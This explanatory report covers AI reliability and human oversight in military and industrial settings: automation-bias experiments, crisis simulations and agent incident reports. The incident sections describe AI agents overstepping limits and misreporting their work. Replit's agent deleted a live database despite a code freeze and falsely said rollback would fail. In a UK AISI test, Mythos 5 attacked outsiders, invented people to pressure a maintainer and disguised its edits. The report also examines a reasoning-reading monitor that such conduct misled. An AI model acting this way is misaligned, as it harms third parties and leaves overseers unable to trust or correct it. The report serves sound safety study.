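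The models seldom gave a warning when they were wrong, and they declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong answers. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A language model labelled these failures, and a second model that labelled them found less hedging but a similar gap between companies. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as much when they are right, in which case their doubt would be of little use to a supervisor.

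*HumanSightBench* (2026), a collection of 2,876 questions, also found that models were consistently weak on visual tasks that people do easily. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting enclosed regions and connected shapes, three people averaged 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. That test dates from July and used older models than the top-scoring ones in Kelly and colleagues' exam, so the gap may have narrowed.

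The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the exam includes only questions that at least one of the screening models got wrong. It also excludes questions that fewer than three in four people solved, which raises the human score. People working without tools got 90.8% of the remaining questions right, but they answered only one question from each group, once, so their consistency is unknown. People did best on images and worst on mathematics and rules, while the models did the reverse. This difference is a good reason to have a person check a model's interpretation of an image, provided that the person looks at the image and not just at the model's answer.

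### Plans and crises

Testers can mark a system right or wrong on whether it recognised a missile or a crack, but they need experts to judge the response it chooses, because there are often several acceptable responses and many bad ones.

In a US military exercise called DASH-2, reported in 2025, people and AI tools each had to plan how to strike a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI Writes Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all of the software's plans would have worked, so the speed is less useful than it appears because someone has to find the bad ones. If an officer took five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff needed to write theirs. If the officer skipped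 the check, nobody might notice an unworkable plan until the aircraft were in the air.

Advice in an international crisis is much harder to test than a military plan, which officers can check against fuel, distances and weapons. Researchers can have language models play a country's leaders in an invented crisis and record how often they choose to escalate. Manson says in Bateman and Manson that several studies have found a tendency towards escalation, and that models also tend to agree with the person questioning them. The United States is beginning to try reasoning models on questions of deterrence, though Manson does not think it will rely heavily on the answers.

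One reason for caution about simulations of this kind is that a model's choices may depend on the wording of its instructions. If a prompt tells the model to win before a deadline, an attack may reflect the deadline more than a general preference for force. Testers can check this by changing the wording and running the game again. A result that depends on the prompt would still be a concern, because an officer under pressure might write a very similar prompt.

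The games are also unrealistic. A model can often tell that it is in a game, and its choices kill nobody. It may also act alone, while a real leader has advisers, allies and days to reconsider. This objection has some force, but the experiments with Mythos 5 described earlier weaken it, because that model kept attacking after it was given ample evidence that its target was real. Those experiments involved a software project rather than a war, so they show only that such behaviour is not always caused by a belief that the situation is unreal.

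The most serious gap in these simulations is often the lack of a human comparison. A model that escalates in 60 of 100 games is more cautious than experienced officers if they escalate in 80 of the same games, but far more dangerous if they escalate in only 20. Without the officers' results, researchers cannot tell whether the 60 reflects the model or a scenario that pushes almost anyone towards war. Simulations are more useful for finding out what changes a model's behaviour, such as a deadline or a threat, than for predicting how often it would recommend an attack in a real crisis.

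### Readiness for use

The US military has long rated new equipment by technology readiness level, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI system can reach level 7, which requires a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also leaves out data quality and whether users understand the system.

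They propose five further requirements that a system would have to meet before deployment. The last column lists cases described earlier that each requirement might have caught.

| Requirement | What assessors would examine | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system stays within its orders, the law and its users' intentions | Mythos 5 attacking an outsider's project |
| Justified confidence | Test results across many conditions, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail | Uber's car and a pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
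| Governance | Who is accountable, how the system is monitored and what happens after an update | Waymo's update and the school buses |
| Data readiness | Whether training and test data cover the conditions of use | The Air Force's missile classifier |
| Human readiness | Whether operators know the system's limits and can step in | The Gettysburg's crew and the faulty IFF |

The data requirement is probably the easiest to apply. Anyone who had compared the classifier's training images with the second sensor's view would have seen the mismatch before the test, even without understanding the network. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that alignment is much harder, because complete assurance is arguably impossible and someone has to decide how much is enough. They leave most of the thresholds open. They would also allow a system with a known weakness into use if the need were urgent. That is realistic,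 but officials also gave urgency as their reason for ignoring the alerts about old targets in Iran.

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested, however demanding the tests. Retraining Maven overnight made it useful in Ukraine, but results for one version might not hold for the next unless someone repeated the tests. Results may also stop holding if the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Browne and Bailey therefore want armed forces to log performance in the field and reassess a system when a new kind of failure appears. That works for failures that somebody notices, but finding the others takes random checks. These are easy in a factory, where staff can pull items off the line, and much harder after an airstrike.

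Testing parts separately can also miss faults in how they work together. Manson describes an autonomous boat that accidentally switched to autonomous mode while another boat was towing it out to sea. It turned, threw the other boat's captain into the water and headed towards the captain. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures. Testing how well the boat recognised ships would not have exposed the fault, because the boat was not supposed to be driving itself at the time.

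Confirming a very low error rate takes tens of thousands of trials without an error, and few of the tests described here come close. But more trials would not have saved the Tornado crew in 2003, because testers had already found the fault in the Patriot system and nobody had acted on it.

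## Experiments on the people who supervise AI

When tests miss a fault, or nobody acts on the results, the last safeguard is usually a person who has to approve the system's output. Accident inquiries don't cover the mistakes these people catch, but researchers can plant errors in an experiment and count how many get through. They look for automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own judgement or another person's.

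### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone campaign in which a robot's advice was no better than chance. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Half of the photographs carried a mark for enemies and half a mark for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried. The robot agreed with half of the answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether they were correct. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, to make them take the task seriously, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

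In a laboratory, 135 students reversed their answer in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In an online version, 423 adults did so in 67%. These figures cover both right and wrong first answers, though people were somewhat less likely to reverse right ones. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72% on first answers to 54% after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. A life-size machine had no more influence than a projection of it, and online participants reversed 65% of their answers when a plain device disagreed through a text box.

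Some of this deference was reasonable, given what people knew. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether any answer had been right, and the online participants rated its ability at the task well above their own. Suppose someone who is right 65% of the time believes that the robot is right 75% of the time. If that belief is true, the robot has about a 62% chance of being right when the two disagree, so switching makes sense. Their mistake was assuming that the robot was competent. An officer who receives a targeting program without its error rates could easily make the same assumption.

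The participants also could not check, because the mark was gone. The experiment therefore tests how far people defer when they are unsure, not whether they examine evidence in front of them. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with military or police experience. It is mildly reassuring that people who had first answered "civilian" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first answered "enemy", so bad advice to kill had less influence than bad advice to hold fire.

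### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could often check the answer. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more rounds. In most of these, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

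People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The estimate for those with the most background is less certain because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. Much of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the rates measure how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them.

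Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after advice from AI. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed 18% of their answers, while those who had identified none changed over 25%.

In *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison group came from all nine countries, so it does not represent the American public.

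Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to confirm the right answer, to isolate errors that people could have caught. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the comparison group did so at nearly the same rate for both.

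Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, but they say they cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task from the start, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the comparison group. They also took part three years later, when AI tools were far more familiar. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but cannot separate the effect of being a cadet from that of answering in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

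Kahn and colleagues also caution that individual bias is only one source of risk. If an army's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, accidents can follow even when operators themselves have no such bias. Their experiment could not test this, because each cadet worked alone and without orders. It also could not measure omission errors, because the machine never failed to report a problem.

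### Rejecting good advice

The cadets seemed no better than the comparison group at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. They are supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the analysis includes 1,592 trials from the comparison group, about as many as had any AI advice at all (702 people had five easy rounds each, with advice in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials). Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict people only about half the time, so the "rejections" seem to include many cases in which someone kept a right answer that the AI had confirmed. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are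 confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. The finding that wrong advice misled the cadets less often is more reliable, because they probably started with more right answers, which gave wrong advice more chances to mislead them.

An Israeli study offers better evidence of aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference.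 The researchers found no automation bias.

Of these experiments, this one has the participants and equipment closest to those of real targeting. But approval rates alone cannot show whether people catch errors. Someone who rejects more of a machine's proposals may be rejecting bad strikes or good ones, and more detail could raise approval of both. The participants also knew that nobody would die, and Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limits.

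Trusting AI too little can do harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, a study of people interpreting medical images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten and people responded in the same way, their accuracy would rise by more than 11 points overall. Teaching them to ignore the AI would then do more harm than good, unless the errors it caused were much more serious than the ones it prevented.

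Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes incident as a fatal case of algorithm aversion. They state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The navy's inquiry does not support that account. The crew had to identify the aircraft themselves, and they seem to have believed a colleague rather than distrusted Aegis.

### Why accidents suggest more trust than the military experiments

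Inquiries into the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents found too much trust in automation, while the two studies of military participants found little overtrust, and these findings can both be right. Suppose that air-defence software wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles over several years, and that crews accept 8% of the wrong labels, as the cadets did. The crews would catch 92 of the errors and fire at eight aircraft. An inquiry into any of those eight cases would find a crew that trusted the software too much, and nobody would investigate the other 92.

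The accidents may also have involved errors that were harder to check. The cadets could compare the picture with a guide, but the Patriot crew saw only the symbol for an incoming missile. Holbrook's participants had nothing to check either, and they usually deferred to the AI. However, when Horowitz and Kahn varied the difficulty within a single experiment, people changed their answers only about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and also allowed less time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of visibility and time.

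Time pressure alone probably explains less than one might expect. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over their first answer, yet they still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. The cadets mostly resisted bad advice, even though they had only seconds to identify each aircraft. Time pressure may matter more when it prevents a useful check, such as looking at a recent photograph of a target.

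None of these participants did their task in combat, and the experiments did not vary workload. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired participants did not use the automatic cues any differently but became more confident in their false alarms. Fatigue may therefore be dangerous because it reduces doubt, even if it doesn't increase reliance on the machine. The cues did not improve performance when participants were alert.

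The effect of rank is harder to assess because all the West Point participants were cadets. Research on doctors suggests that experience only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A senior officer might resist bad advice better than a cadet, but rank could also make matters worse if juniors hesitate to question a system their commander has endorsed.

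Some apparent trust in machines may be trust in any adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an invented war. After receiving written advice to minimise total deaths, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human changed their answer. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. There was no right answer and no group without advice, so some might have changed simply because the researchers asked again. But if people defer to human colleagues just as readily, replacing a machine's recommendation with a person's would not remove the danger.

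The most important difference may be that real errors are rare. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, and participants got no feedback after the practice rounds, so they never built up trust through a long run of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' 8% may therefore be too low for an operator whose system has been right for months. This would be hard to test directly, because each participant would need about 10,000 trials to see ten errors from an aid that errs once in 1,000 cases.

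Evidence from real work is limited and sometimes disputed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a program in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The program may be much more reliable when it gives a low-risk rating, so some of this agreement could be justified. The reports of 20-second reviews of targets proposed by Lavender also suggest too much trust. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty decisions are probably wrong, and attribute the outcomes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

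### Attempts to improve checking

Supervisors who must answer before seeing the AI's answer have to think about the case first. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. A fictitious AI system also assessed each defendant's guilt, and its assessment matched the evidence in two cases and contradicted it in the last. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged it afterwards. Both groups also had to confirm or change the AI's assessment.

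| Share of people who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: their own judgement | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| AI wrong: after confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: their own judgement, correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people who made their own judgment before seeing its assessment gave far better answers, but they lost most of this advantage once they saw it. The remaining nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people simply accepted the AI's error, but many of the others settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

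A first judgement may therefore be more useful if the organisation records it. If a second person had reviewed every case in which the first judgement differed from the AI's, they would have checked at least two-thirds of the AI's errors. But they would also have checked about four in ten of its correct answers, by a rough estimate from the last row of the table, because people judging alone were often wrong when the AI was right.

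Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. When the evidence suggested innocence but the AI's assessment was guilt, people who had judged the case before seeing that assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen it first. The wrong advice shifted opinions even in easy cases, though both groups still leaned towards innocence.

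Psychologists call measures that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions as having positive effects. But the results depend on the setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

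It may help to interrupt people only when they trust the machine too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forcing users to pause when they reported high trust improved their final decisions. When trust was low, the researchers displayed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before showing the recommendation, but users remained just as reluctant to follow good advice.

Explaining the machine's advice has had mixed results, and can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Explanations should therefore help people more in checking a building's label, as at Minab, than in checking a judgement that someone is a militant. More detail also closed the gap in the Israeli experiments, which is an improvement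 only if the system's recommendations deserved that trust.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists showing the machine's uncertainty as a remedy that has no effect, based on one study. It could even mislead people if the confidence figures are wrong. The Air Force's overconfident missile classifier, for example, would have given an operator a strong reason not to check.

The evidence for training is indirect. The West Point results are consistent with AI education helping officers, and Horowitz and Kahn's practice scores suggest that people who are skilled at the task itself depend less on advice. Neither study assigned training at random, so other differences between people could explain both patterns. If task skill does protect people, they need to keep practising it, because, as Bainbridge warned, skills fade when a machine does most of the work. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition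 in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that armed forces should also develop practical judgement, since no set of rules can cover every morally relevant feature of a situation. The paper offers arguments, not experimental data, and acknowledges that a person who is formally in control may lack the understanding or the time to intervene.

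## Incident reports: software agents in industrial operations

A supervisor can reject a recommendation before anyone acts on it. An agent that edits software or data may take hundreds of steps between human checks, so its mistakes have often taken effect by the time anyone sees them. The damage depends mostly on what the agent had permission to change and whether someone can reverse those changes.

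### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days and kept the app's database of executive contacts on the same platform. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and had told the agent to show every proposed change before making it.

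Lemkin made the deletion public on 18 July in a post with screenshots of the agent's replies. SFist (2025) reports that the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own mistake without access to what caused it. Only logs of the commands and the text the agent was working from could confirm the explanation.

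According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data and concluded that the agent had either invented the answer or not known what was possible. Accounts differ on who restored the data and how, but they agree that it was restored. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the data might have been lost permanently.

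According to Replit's description of the function, quoted by The Stack, a successful rollback also reverses later edits and the AI's conversation context. Anyone investigating why an agent failed should therefore copy the conversation before rolling back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced three changes: automatic separation of the development database from the live one, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. The separation is probably the most valuable, because it works even when an agent ignores an instruction. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the platform did not enforce.

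The engineer Vanlightly describes a similar case from a few days later, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted a user's files while the user was just trying it out. Lists of incidents can make the consequences look worse than they were. The AI Incident Database's Replit entry has "Loss of Production Data" in its title, so anyone counting titles would miss that the data was recovered.

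### Amazon, 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's cloud services was down for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed only in part of mainland China.

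Amazon blamed user error. It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before acting. It also said AI's involvement was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual change could have had the same effect.

The two accounts are compatible, because the outage required both a destructive choice and the permission to carry it out. Suppose an agent chooses a destructive command in one task in 1,000, and access controls fail to stop one such command in 100. One task in 100,000 would then cause an outage, and making either failure ten times rarer would make outages ten times rarer. Amazon's argument shows that a person with the same permissions could have caused the outage, but not that a person would have been as likely to delete the environment.

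In March, Amazon's shopping site failed for several hours. The Financial Times then reported that an internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a series of incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. The note is good evidence that managers were worried, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the failures. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their role. Neither account shows whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code that AI now writes.

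### Power, logistics and plant control

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a language-model agent damaging a power grid, disrupting a logistics network or mishandling a plant's controls. This may be because few operators let agents change live controls. It may also be because companies do not disclose such errors, since a bad setting that ruins a day's output but injures nobody may not attract regulators or reporters.

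An agent's error in a plant could be much harder to reverse than the one in the Replit case. Lemkin got the data back because an earlier version still existed, but no rollback can undo a chemical spill or restore a burnt-out transformer. The weakness in permissions could still be very similar. If an agent that tunes a simulated furnace also has access to the real one, the real furnace's only protection may be an instruction to leave it alone.

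### The UK test that reached outsiders

The most detailed public record of an agent acting against outsiders comes from a cybersecurity test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute asked seven models to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. The institute left the internet open so the agents could download tools, and it disabled the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks in public versions of the models. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to respect limits.

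In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that acted this way in one run in five would still get through nine runs without an incident about 13% of the time, so these results do not rule out such behaviour in any of them. The Mythos 5 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

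In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project and invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Hiding its actions would have made the harm harder to detect. The Replit agent, by contrast, admitted the deletion but misreported whether the data was recoverable.

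The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the institute discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Outsiders provided the other safeguards when the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting real-world harm and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. But it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

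An error in the test's prompt partly explains this behavior. In some runs, it made the challenge look impossible unless the agent went beyond its intended scope. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Harm that a model can identify but does not avoid

The institute's replay of the incident in October 2026 is the main evidence that a system can recognise a harm without acting on that recognition. Mythos 5 often called the attack harmful when asked, but learning that its target was a real outsider did not make it attack less. It continued in all 25 replays in which Järviniemi and colleagues had inserted all 16 corrections, which makes a true rate below about 89% unlikely. With an explicit ban, it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.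 These counts include runs in which the model only prepared for a harmful step.

The experiment favored the model in one respect. The model's original summary of its work had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral terms before adding any corrections, so the model no longer relied on its own misleading notes.

They also examined the reasons models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of faulty argument, all of which favoured the answer that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In 17%, it assumed that the exercise had authorised the attack, and argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a genuine exercise would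 never authorise an attack on an outsider.

If simple incompetence caused these errors, some of the bad arguments should have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Anthropic models also made fewer of these errors. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion depends on what would let the model finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded this, but they knew little about the training and call their evidence indirect.

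Models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may never have considered the question that the researchers put to it directly, which could also explain part of the gap. If so, requiring an agent to assess the harm before each irreversible step might help, but it would probably not be enough, since some models did consider possible harm and continued.

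The researchers then tested whether the incident was specific to one model or situation. They put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
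| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring because a model that stops when it cannot create an account may continue once it can. Its rate of harm could therefore rise as it becomes more capable or gains more access. The first result could badly mislead a company that tested such an agent with few permissions and then gave it more.

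The scores may also be too high for some models and too low for others. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results it received as fabricated, so it might behave better in a real network. The newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse when nothing suggests a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

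### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

By then, Anthropic had already studied similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, some of which did affect outside systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target,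 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic discovered these incidents only when it searched old transcripts, and the models had not tried to hide their actions.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models stated. It did so partly because of an experiment in which it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results from the incident one at a time, without the preceding work. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. The results were therefore clear enough to identify the system as real, and something about being in the middle of the task changed how the model interpreted them.

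Replays also indicated that the two models failed for different reasons. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was a permitted target. It went ahead with the attack significantly less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised it, which suggests misjudged harm. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, which suggests unheeded harm.

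However, Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replay once the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In the UK replay, 16 corrections were not enough. The results do not directly conflict, because the two experiments used different incidents and inserted the evidence in different ways. Together they suggest that evidence can stop the model, but that changing its actions takes far more evidence than changing its answers. Operators should not rely on evidence to stop it, because a real plant or network will seldom provide evidence as explicit as a researcher can.

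Anthropic also tested which monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. One that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Like the reviewers at Minab who relied on one database entry, the monitor took its information from the source that was wrong. A useful check on an agent needs evidence independent of the agent's reasoning, such as a record of which systems the agent contacted.

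XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations disagree about why newer models do better. Anthropic thinks better training explains at least some of the improvement, and found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the newer models are also better at noticing such tests. The training experiment gives Anthropic's explanation some support, but it measured reasoning on a test, and a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested could still be dangerous in a plant.

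All of these incidents began with an instruction to attack something, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A maintenance agent would have no such instruction, and its operator could leave the usual safeguards on, so the rates in these tests cannot be used to estimate rates in industry. Zhou and colleagues also found the underlying gap between judgement and action outside cybersecurity, in agents that booked appointments and did other office work.

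### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage. The failures had drawn attention to AI because they followed months of incidents involving agents.

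Five prominent failures in a week can happen by chance. If 50 large organisations each had one newsworthy outage a year, at random and independently, the average week would have about one, but roughly 15% of years would include a calendar week with five or more. These figures are invented, and real outages are not fully independent, because organisations share suppliers and install updates at similar times. Even so, a cluster alone is weak evidence that agents caused the failures.

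Blaming an agent requires more specific evidence: a log showing that it issued the harmful command, and a reason to think that the failure would not have happened otherwise. Replit confirmed that its agent had deleted the data. The Associated Press described only an indirect link between AI and the November outages. Organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and a rushed repair can bring down a system even if people write and install all of it. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this repair work.

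## Comparing simple and complex functions

In the hypothetical press accident, the harm grew and there was less time to notice the error as the machine went from taking a picture to moving the plate. If that pattern holds generally, errors become more harmful and harder to notice as systems take on more complex functions. Accident reports are a poor test of this, because a warship's radar and a coding agent differ in much more than complexity. A better test would keep the task the same and vary how much of it the machine does.

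### Experiments that vary the degree of automation

The best evidence of this kind is a 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, which combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Its main finding was that automation helps while it works, but the more of the job it does, the worse people perform when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

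The analysts counted one version of a system as more automated than another if the machine did a larger share of a function or took over a later function. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when more automation goes with better performance. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked. In the nine experiments that also measured how people performed after the automation broke down and they had to do the job themselves, the average for that performance was −0.34.

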